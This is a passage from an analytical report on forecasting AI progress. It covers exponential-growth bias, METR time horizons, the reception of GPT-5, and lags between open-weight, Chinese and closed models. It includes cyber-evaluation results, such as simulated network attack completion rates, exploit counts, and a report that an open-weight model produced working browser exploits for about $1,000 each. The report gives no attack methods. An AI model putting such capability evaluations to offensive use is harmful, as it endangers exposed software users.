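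Epidemiologists also knew why the numbers were growing. Kucharski explains that one person might infect two others, who each infect two more, so the growth follows from how the disease spreads. Nobody has a comparably simple explanation for why the time horizon should keep multiplying by a constant factor.

Forecasters also get feedback more slowly on AI. With cases doubling every three days, a forecaster could find out within two weeks whether the curve was holding. Five doublings of the time horizon take 18 months even at the faster of METR's rates.

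Mechanically extrapolating the epidemic's early growth would have failed as badly by May as linear thinking did in March. At a doubling every three days, 200,000 infections would have become 330 million, the whole American population, in about 32 days. That did not happen, because people stayed at home and governments closed schools and businesses.

### Experiments on exponential growth

Psychologists had been studying the mistake for decades before the pandemic. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people short series of numbers, such as a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to continue the series. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise the result with a simple model. If the true series is

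y = e^(bx),

where *x* is the number of the year, it grows by a factor of e^b each year. People continued it as though the factor were

α × e^(βb),

with α equal to 1 or slightly more and β usually below 0.2. For the pollution index b is 1, so the true factor is about 2.7. With β at 0.2 the perceived factor is only 1.2. Five years after reaching 148, the index should be about 22,000, and a person with that β would expect about 400.

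Giving people more of the series did not help, according to the title of the 1978 paper. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that the underestimation was considerably smaller when they presented the numbers as a decreasing series. About a quarter of the people who saw figures in this form gave the statistically correct answer.

Economists have since looked for the bias in household finance, where compound interest makes savings and debts grow exponentially. In an experiment reported in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected retirement savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with a stronger bias borrow more and save less. They measured the bias with a single question about interest rates in American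 surveys from 1977 and 1983.

Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measured it more directly. They gave a representative sample of Americans ten questions about the value of financial assets and paid them for accuracy. Participants answered online and could use a calculator or ask a friend. For each person the researchers estimated an accuracy, *a*, from the formula

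perceived growth = (1 + a × i)^T + (1 − a) × i × T,

where *i* is the growth rate per period and *T* is the number of periods. With a = 1 the formula gives exponential growth, and with a = 0 it gives a straight line. The median accuracy was 0.6. About a third of the participants were at 0, and 96% were below 1. The table applies the formula to a quantity that doubles every period.

| Doublings | True growth | Median participant (a = 0.6) | Fully biased participant (a = 0) |
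|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 12.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 114 | 11 |

Accuracy did not correlate with age or education, and showing people a graph made no difference. Participants with full accuracy had 55% to 90% more savings than fully biased ones with similar incomes and education. This correlation doesn't show that accuracy led to the savings, because people who are careful with money may simply have learned how interest works.

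The pandemic let researchers test the bias on something many people were following. In the second half of March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online experiments with Americans, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth, by 45.7% on average. Someone with the same bias about AI would remember last year's models as better than they were, and so would see less improvement.

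In the second experiment, a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days partly corrected the guesses. In the third, every participant learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half gave the final number directly. The other half worked towards it in three-day steps, and their final estimates were 173% higher. Both the warning and the steps also raised support for social distancing. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were easier to correct than in earlier studies because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. The steps may also have helped because doubling a number five times is easier than imagining the result.

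These findings make it likely that many people would underestimate AI progress if it were exponential, but they don't show that it is. In the savings experiments, the researchers chose the growth law, and in the Covid studies, they could compare guesses with official counts. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most real exponential processes run up against some limit, so a logistic curve may describe the long run better. A person who expects the time horizon to triple next year when METR's trend implies a tenfold rise may be neglecting compound growth, or may have considered chips and electricity and concluded that the trend will slow. We can't tell which from the forecast alone. These experiments also did not test the opposite mistake of expecting exponential growth to continue after it has ended.

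### Why consecutive releases look alike

Even an unbiased user would struggle to notice steady growth from one release to the next. Suppose the old model completes a user's tasks half the time, and the new model's horizon is longer by the amount the trend predicts. The table shows the new model's success rate on those tasks, calculated from METR's success curve with GPT-5's slope. It also shows how many tasks the user would have to try with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

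| Time between the two models | New success rate, 7-month doubling | Tasks needed per model | New success rate, 3.6-month doubling | Tasks needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 52% | about 10,000 | 54% | about 2,600 |
| 6 months | 62% | about 270 | 72% | about 75 |
| 12 months | 72% | about 70 | 87% | about 20 |

People form an opinion of a model after trying only a few tasks, not thousands. If a company releases a model every month, its users will see no difference between one release and the next, even while the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Somebody who skips a year and then tries again will notice at once. For the same reason, enthusiasts can't establish in an afternoon that a model is much better than the one released a month earlier. An exponential curve has no point where growth suddenly takes off, so no particular release has to feel like a turning point.

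Frequent releases make progress look slower to users but can make it look faster on a chart. The simplest example is a chart that counts record-setting models or plots each model's rank. A company whose models gain 12 ECI points in a year sets one record if it releases once and twelve if it releases monthly, although the total gain is the same.

A change in release frequency can also distort progress measured by the best model available each day. If a company improves steadily and releases its current model every six months, the public model is on average three months behind the company's own. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average delay falls to two weeks. The public gains two and a half months of progress once, without the researchers working any faster, so the year of the switch appears to contain about 14 and a half months of progress.

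Epoch AI accounted for release frequency when it tested whether capabilities had accelerated. In one version of its data, it carried the best score forward unchanged until a better model appeared, so release frequency could still affect the result. In another, it drew a straight line between consecutive record-setting models and took a value for each day from that line. If a company improves steadily, the line is the same whether it releases models monthly or twice a year. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held in both versions, so more frequent releases probably don't explain the acceleration it found.

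### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Earlier full-number versions had been dramatic improvements. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that GPT-3 was the first of the series to be useful and that GPT-4 passed a bar exam. After that, according to Wildeford, only the reasoning models o1 and o3 caused a comparable shock, and most other releases were steady increments. o3 impressed people when OpenAI demonstrated it in December 2024, and its release four months later seemed underwhelming against the expectations the demonstration had raised.

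The number on GPT-5 therefore invited a comparison with GPT-4, while regular users compared it with o3.

| GPT-5 compared with | Time between releases | Growth in 50% horizon, first suite | Implied doubling time | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29 months | 27-fold | 6 months | 23.8 points |
| o3 | under 4 months | 1.5-fold | 7 months | 2.9 points |

Measured by time horizon, both comparisons fit METR's long-run trend. On tasks that o3 completed half the time, GPT-5 would have completed about 58%, a real gain, but one that few users could have detected. The ECI results better support the users' disappointment. A gain of 2.9 points in under four months is about 9 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since the first reasoning models. With only one pair of models, that difference could easily be noise.

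Many people nevertheless drew large conclusions. A commenter on ryan_greenblatt's post wrote that the modest update had lengthened many people's timelines, their estimates of how long it will take to reach AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, treated the release as proof that AGI was not imminent. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* replied that the only argument offered so far for this view was the name "GPT-5". The same article quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who at the end of August still thought companies could build very powerful AI by the end of 2026. The article predicts neither outcome and describes Clark's dates as much too early.

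Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research made a more careful update. Greenblatt had thought fast growth in reinforcement learning might produce an 8-hour horizon by that summer, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress in 2025 had still been somewhat faster than the historical rate, which counted against the idea that AI had reached the top of an S-curve soon after GPT-4. Greenblatt's probabilities for the full automation of AI research changed as follows.

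| Full automation of AI research by | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

The probability for the nearer date fell by two fifths, while the probability for the later one hardly changed, because the year's evidence was mostly against a sudden jump. In a comment on the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt said that the update came mainly from 2025 as a whole, and that GPT-5 was just the occasion for writing it up. Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

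tdko read the 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against AI 2027, whose chart had a faster-than-exponential curve reaching 4 hours by the end of the year. One of the forecast's authors answered that the curve was a simplification, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the central path of the full model. METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, so it was well short of 4 hours even at the top.

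The results changed several times over the next six months. The table compares later models with GPT-5, using the first suite for the first three models and version 1.1 for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Relative to GPT-5 | Implied doubling time since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 1 h 53 min | 0.8 | none, it was shorter |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1.2 | 14 months |
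| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 2.1 | 3.3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | about 12 h | 3.4 | 3.4 months |

After Sonnet 4.5, one commenter on tdko's post suggested that the exponential might be turning into an S-curve, but admitted that this was a single data point. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also seemed to show almost no progress when compared only with GPT-5, but METR called it on trend. METR's interval for the model ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which allowed for anything from a large fall to more than a doubling from GPT-5. Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and once METR had measured it, the apparent doubling time since August dropped from 14 months to just over three.

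Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time would have put the best horizon of February 2026 at about seven and a half hours on version 1.1. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but when it used only private tasks it got 7 hours 11 minutes, very close to the forecast. That winter's models clearly showed that GPT-5 was not a plateau, but it remains unsettled whether Greenblatt's slower pace was wrong.

### How findings age

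GPT-5's ranking shows how far the frontier has moved since its release. According to Epoch AI's page *GPT-5*, the model ranked first of 136 models when it was released. By late 2026 it ranked 71st of 242, because 70 of the 106 later models had overtaken it.

| | GPT-5 | Best model by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150 | 173 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10% | 96% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 22% | 100% |
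| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 91% | 100% |

GPT-5 still fails nine tenths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but later models have disproved any claim made in August 2025 that AI can't solve them. The results in the last row hardly changed because GPT-5 was already near the top of that test, so a reader who knew only that score would think AI had made little progress.

Studies of people using AI go out of date in a more complicated way. In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. This is a useful corrective to Schrittwieser's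 essay, because these programmers overrated current AI instead of underrating it.

Within a year of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, the longest horizon had grown about twelvefold. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study which suggests that newer models speed programmers up materially, but METR warns that the original design no longer gives reliable numbers. Some programmers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it.

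Withholding tasks from a study can hide some of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them. The total falls from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the programmer withholds three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the remaining seven take 12 hours instead of 14, and the measured saving is only 14%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in its raw data, but it can't tell how much larger without knowing which tasks people withheld.

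Many programmers also run several AI agents at once, so the time recorded for each task no longer reflects how much they produce. A programmer who supervises three agents for three hours and finishes three tasks would be recorded as spending three hours on each. If each task would have taken two hours by hand, the trial would record a 50% slowdown, even though the programmer's output had doubled. METR is looking for other methods, including automated analysis of the agents' working records.

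The 19% figure no longer describes current AI tools, and the follow-up doesn't provide a reliable replacement. The finding about self-assessment is less dated because it concerns the programmers rather than the models. People who feel that an agent has doubled their speed in 2026 may well be right, but that feeling is still poor evidence of a speedup.

A model can be months old by the time an evaluation of it is published. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists reports on o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max dated the same day the models were released. OpenAI made this possible by giving METR early access. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without the company's involvement, and those reports came six to seven weeks after release. Its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came more than four months after release, even though Anthropic cooperated.

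Academic work usually takes longer, and its age is best measured from the tested model's release to the day it is read. In December 2026, METR's programmer trial was 17 months old, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it tested, was nearly 22 months old. Over 22 months, the horizon grows about ninefold if it doubles every 7 months, and almost 70-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Counting from publication would give only about fivefold and 26-fold growth.

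### What to record with a judgement

"GPT-5 can do two-hour tasks" leaves out most of what a later reader needs. The table sets out a fuller version.

| Detail | GPT-5 in METR's test | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-5 with reasoning, in METR's scaffold | ChatGPT also offered a version that did not reason |
| Date | August 2025 | The reader may take the result for the current frontier |
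| Task | First suite, mostly software work with automatic scoring | Version 1.1 gives the same model 3 h 34 min |
| Success rate | 2 h 17 min at 50%, 25 min at 80% | The two differ more than fivefold |
| Uncertainty | 1 to 4.5 hours at 50% | A small change between models may be noise |

Identifying the version being judged was particularly hard with GPT-5. ChatGPT used a router, a program that sent each question either to the model with reasoning or to the one without, so two people could have tried "GPT-5" on the same afternoon and judged different systems.

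Kucharski recommends writing predictions down, because people easily forget how badly they misjudged a growing quantity. Judgements about AI also improve when they include a prediction for a later date. In August 2025, tdko wrote that no model was likely to reach an 80% horizon of 3 hours 20 minutes, eight times GPT-5's, that year. By the end of December, the longest 50% horizon METR had published was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.5's 80% horizon to reach tdko's threshold, its success rate would have had to fall more than four times as steeply as GPT-5's as tasks got longer, so the prediction almost certainly held. The claim that GPT-5 had shown AGI not to be imminent gave no number or date, so nobody could check it in the same way.

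## Turning months of lead or lag into differences in capability

Two models released six months apart can look very different or nearly the same, depending on the measure. At METR's latest pace, their time horizons differ about threefold. But on a varied set of tasks where the older model succeeds half the time, the newer one succeeds about 72% of the time. On a single task, the newer model may always succeed where the older one always fails.

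### One six-month lead in three units

Moving *s* months along the trend multiplies the horizon by 2^(s/d), where *d* is the doubling time. In METR's success curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are proportional to the horizon raised to the power β. For tasks of a fixed length, this gives

new odds = old odds × 2^(β × s/d).

With GPT-5's β of about 0.81, a six-month lead multiplies the odds by 2.6 if horizons double every 3.6 months, and by 1.6 if they double every 7 months.

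| Older model's success rate | Newer model, 3.6-month doubling | Newer model, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 15% |
| 50% | 72% | 62% |
| 90% | 96% | 94% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

Raising an AI's success rate from 10% to 90% on tasks of a given length multiplies its odds of success by 81. That takes nearly eight doublings of the horizon, or about 28 months at the faster pace and four and a half years at the slower one.

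Figures from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) allow a rough check of the formula. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that success on hour-long software tasks had risen to over 40%, from under 5% in late 2023. Starting from 5%, the formula predicts 27% after two years at the slower pace and 69% at the faster one, so the measured rise is within the predicted range.

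The third unit is the ECI. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on it since late 2024, so a six-month lead is about 7 points. On a benchmark where the older model scores 50%, a model 7 points higher would score 64% if the benchmark has WeirdML's slope and 81% if it has ARC-AGI's.

These conversions depend on a slope, β, that nobody knows precisely. METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, give a β of only 0.6. A six-month lead would then raise a 50% success rate to 67%, and going from 10% to 90% would take over three years. If every task under 15 minutes is counted as solved, as in METR's recalculation, the same lead would raise the 50% rate to about 75%.

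### Why gradual progress can look sudden

The 72% is an average over many tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that a model's repeated runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

An older model might always solve five of ten equally long tasks and never solve the others, while a newer model always solves seven. The average success rate rises from 50% to 70%, but no single task improves by 20 points. Two tasks go from never solved to always solved, and the other eight don't change. Someone whose work resembles those two tasks will notice a large improvement, while a colleague whose work resembles the other eight will notice none.

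GPT-5 solved about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon in every run, and another third in none. If the difficulty of these tasks follows a bell curve, six runs per task would produce that pattern only if each task's own success curve were about three times as steep as the average curve. By this rough calculation, a six-month lead at the faster pace would raise the chance of success on a task from 50% to about 94%, and going from 10% to 90% would take about 9 months instead of 28.

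A newer and better model may also fail a task that its predecessor always solved, since even equally able models can fail at different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for extra correlation between runs because a model's ability and a task's difficulty don't fully determine how the model does on that task.

### Long chains of steps and minimum standards

Small differences grow when a job has many steps and one failure ends it. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured this on Moonshot's Kimi K3. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, ExploitBench, asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the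 target. The table gives the results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

The US models got 1.7 times as far on average but finished at least six times as often. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing one attempt in ten would require a success rate of 93.1% per step, and finishing 6.5 in ten would require 98.7%. In that case, raising the success rate per step by less than 6 percentage points would turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works. The steps weren't alike, because if they had been, the models would have stopped at steps 12 and 26 on average, earlier than they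 did.

If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of work, as in a chain of equal steps, a six-month lead would raise a 50% success rate to 80%. METR's fitted curve gives 72%, so the lead compounds less on METR's tasks. Differences between tasks probably explain part of the gap, because they flatten the average curve.

Minimum standards have a similar effect, because a modest improvement can turn a tool that isn't worth using into one people use daily. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes 60% as long as doing the job by hand, and that the user redoes every job the agent gets wrong. Using the agent then saves time only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. At a 50% success rate, using it takes 10% longer on average than doing the job by hand, and at 72% it takes 12% less time.

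*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, describes such a change among open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run them. It says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but interest in a model and use of it can clearly come at different times.

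### Open-weight and closed models

The best closed models, which are available only through their developers' own services, have stayed ahead of the best open-weight models. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months and the average gap at 8 ECI points. That 8-point gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart, so the comparison makes the lag seem about twice as long as the four-month figure does.

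Part of the reason is that scores rise in jumps as new models come out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with an ECI of 151.6, came out on 20 April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro passed that level on 18 November 2025. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, almost 2 points higher than Kimi K2.6. A straight line from GPT-5, at 150.0 in August 2025, to Gemini 3 Pro crosses 151.6 in late September, which would make the lag nearly seven months.

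New releases can also widen the gap without changing the lag. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and Kimi K2.6's distance from the best closed model grew from 6 points to almost 8. The date when a closed model first reached Kimi K2.6's level did not change. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar case from another index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 and was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, while the best closed model already scored 60.

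GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, also shows how much the lag depends on the test. The lags below run from the release of the matching model to that date. They include results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Who compared | Kind of test | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
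| Z.ai | Coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a two-month gap means a 1.5-fold difference in horizon, and a seven-month gap means a 3.8-fold difference. The developer's own figure is the most favorable, and the hardest multi-step test gives the longest lag. UK AISI considers its network attack results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

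Later estimates are at the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capability for GLM-5.3 in October, and one of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly in September.

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before anyone can download the same capability without safeguards. It also says open-weight models have benefits, such as privacy, independent research and low cost.

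Running a cheaper model many times makes up for much less of its lag than the price difference suggests. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid about 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. A user could therefore run DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. But runs on the same task usually end the same way, so DeepSeek V4 Pro would fail many tasks all 44 times. If the runs were independent, a 10% chance of success on each would make at least one success almost certain.

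### Chinese and American models

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so comparing open with closed models overlaps with comparing Chinese with American ones. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. Its combined score was 800, compared with 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

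That is more than the roughly 78% that METR's average curve would give for eight months, probably because CAISI estimates the difficulty of each question separately, so its scale reflects the steeper curves of single tasks.

The combined score hides large differences between tests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, three tests | 96–97% | 96–100% | 0–3 |
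| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software tasks) | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles, non-public set) | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| PortBench (non-public software tasks) | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% | 39 |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked comparable to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not afterwards pick those that favoured American models. But CAISI is a US government body, and its choice of subjects affects the result, since it gives cyber tasks the same weight as mathematics.

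The small gaps on public tests and large ones on private tests suggest that developers train for the public benchmarks, but a poor PortBench score alone doesn't prove that a Chinese developer trained for SWE-Bench Verified. The gap between two American models can change as sharply from one test to the other. In CAISI's July results, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified by 87% to 81% but lost to it on PortBench by 61% to 78%.

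Chinese accounts usually give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of about 3%, a record low, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The same analysts had estimated 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found a gap of 2.7% in March, and quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months.

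Stanford's gap for March was less than a third of Bloomberg Intelligence's for May. American models are unlikely to have pulled so far ahead in two months, so the two groups probably used different scores. A percentage gap also shrinks as models approach a test's maximum score, even when the trailing side has not caught up. DeepSeek V4 Pro was at most 3% behind on mathematics but scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5 on hacking challenges, so a percentage gap means little unless the test is named.

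Estimates of the lag differed most for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. The headline of Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the lag at a couple of weeks. The article quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag.

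Even the benchmark results that Moonshot published were less favourable than those headlines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks, of which Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 was about four months behind on the ECI, and a week after its release UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind in hacking. A model can lead in designing web pages and still be unable to complete a long attack, so whether it has "caught up" may depend on the kind of work.

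American critics of China also have reasons to describe its models as close behind. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) named "near-frontier performance" as one reason American businesses adopt Chinese models, which it considers a security risk. It added that much of the apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, a reference to distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the allegation.

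If the allegation is right, a short lag measures how quickly Chinese developers can copy American models, and it might grow if they lost access to those models. But a company that chose to train less on hacking would produce the same uneven results. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

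### Released and unreleased models

Nobody outside the companies regularly measures how far their internal models are ahead of public ones, but the dates of some demonstrations and releases give a minimum. For example, OpenAI released o3 almost four months after demonstrating it. A gap of that size corresponds to a 1.5-fold difference in horizon at a 7-month doubling time and a 2.1-fold difference at 3.6 months. OpenAI must have had the model before the demonstration, so its lead over the public was longer than that.

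Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for comparing scores because Anthropic kept it from general release but CAISI tested it. The table compares it with two public models from the same CAISI report.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57% | 38% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 66% | 48% | 71% |
| PortBench | 80% | 61% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 90% | 87% | 81% |
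| Stanford mathematics contest | 95% | 96% | 99% |

On the first three tests, Mythos Preview's odds of success were 2.0 to 2.6 times those of Anthropic's own public model. With GPT-5's slope and a 3.6-month doubling time, that is a lead of about four and a half to six months, though the conversion is loose because each test has its own slope. Mythos Preview's lead over the best public models from all companies was smaller, since GPT-5.5 was ahead on the hacking challenges and almost level on PortBench.

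Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a large advance in both finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* tested this by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found a major advance in that skill. According to notes on jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. These leads over a trend line don't show how long the public had to wait for an equally capable model.

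The comparison also understates what insiders can do with the same model. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, while ordinary users get versions that block some requests. These safeguards can make models with identical parameters differ in the capabilities users see.

### Whether faster growth makes a lag matter more

If a follower stays the same number of months behind the leader while growth speeds up, the gap in capability widens. A four-month lag is a 1.5-fold difference in horizon when horizons double every 7 months and a 2.2-fold difference when they double every 3.6 months. On tasks the follower completes half the time, the leader's success rate would be 58% at the slower pace and 65% at the faster one. The wider gap would make only a modest difference to someone with a varied set of tasks.

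It is harder to say whether a month of lag now means a larger difference in capability, as it should if growth has sped up. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were 3 months and 7 ECI points behind. By May 2026, they were 4 months and 8 points behind, which Mantell and Stewart describe as a slight widening. The difference per month of lag therefore fell from about 2.3 points to 2.

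But a point on the October index doesn't seem to be the same size as a point on the May index. Epoch AI compared October's 7 points to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which its May data put at only 2.7 points. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so these averages can't settle the question.

UK AISI's cyber results show how a lag can shrink while the gap in capability grows. AISI estimated the lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. At the midpoints of 8 and 5.5 months, the gap fell from 4.7-fold to 2.9-fold if the cyber horizon doubled every 3.6 months throughout. But if the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6 over that period, the gap grew from 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold. The relative gap stays the same only if the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time.

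### When a lag in months is a fair summary

A lag is the fairer summary when tests use different units or are close to saturation. On Epoch AI's furniture test, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If the rise was steady, a model seven months behind would score about 44%, which is 36 points below the best. On mathematics tests that nearly every strong model passes, the same lag might not show up in the scores. Lags also suit practical questions about when a capability will spread, which is why UK AISI uses them.

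For that purpose, however, the lag has to hold in the future. GLM-5.2 matched the short-task cyber results of February's best models four months later, but UK AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months. This may mean followers are taking longer to match those jumps, although Epoch AI used different tests.

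An average lag is also a poor guide for a job that needs reliability. A buyer who read that Kimi K3 was four months behind might expect slightly worse results everywhere, but it finishes only one long attack in ten where the leaders finish six or seven. The buyer would do better to run each candidate several times on a sample of their own tasks, since a model with a good average can still fail some tasks every time.

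For some purposes, the size of the leader's lead doesn't matter. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The model reportedly worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. An unpatched browser is just as exposed whether the attacker's model is at the frontier or seven months behind it.

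## Projecting the curve to a future date

To project the trend in time horizons, a forecaster chooses the task length that matters, counts the doublings between today's horizon and that length, and multiplies by the doubling time. With *h* for the present horizon, *H* for the threshold and *d* for the doubling time, the wait is

T = d × log₂(H/h).

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month, or 167 hours, is 13.9 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, models would reach a horizon of a working month after about 14 months, in March 2027. If it doubles every 7 months, they would take 27 months and reach it in April 2028.

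### How far each error moves the date

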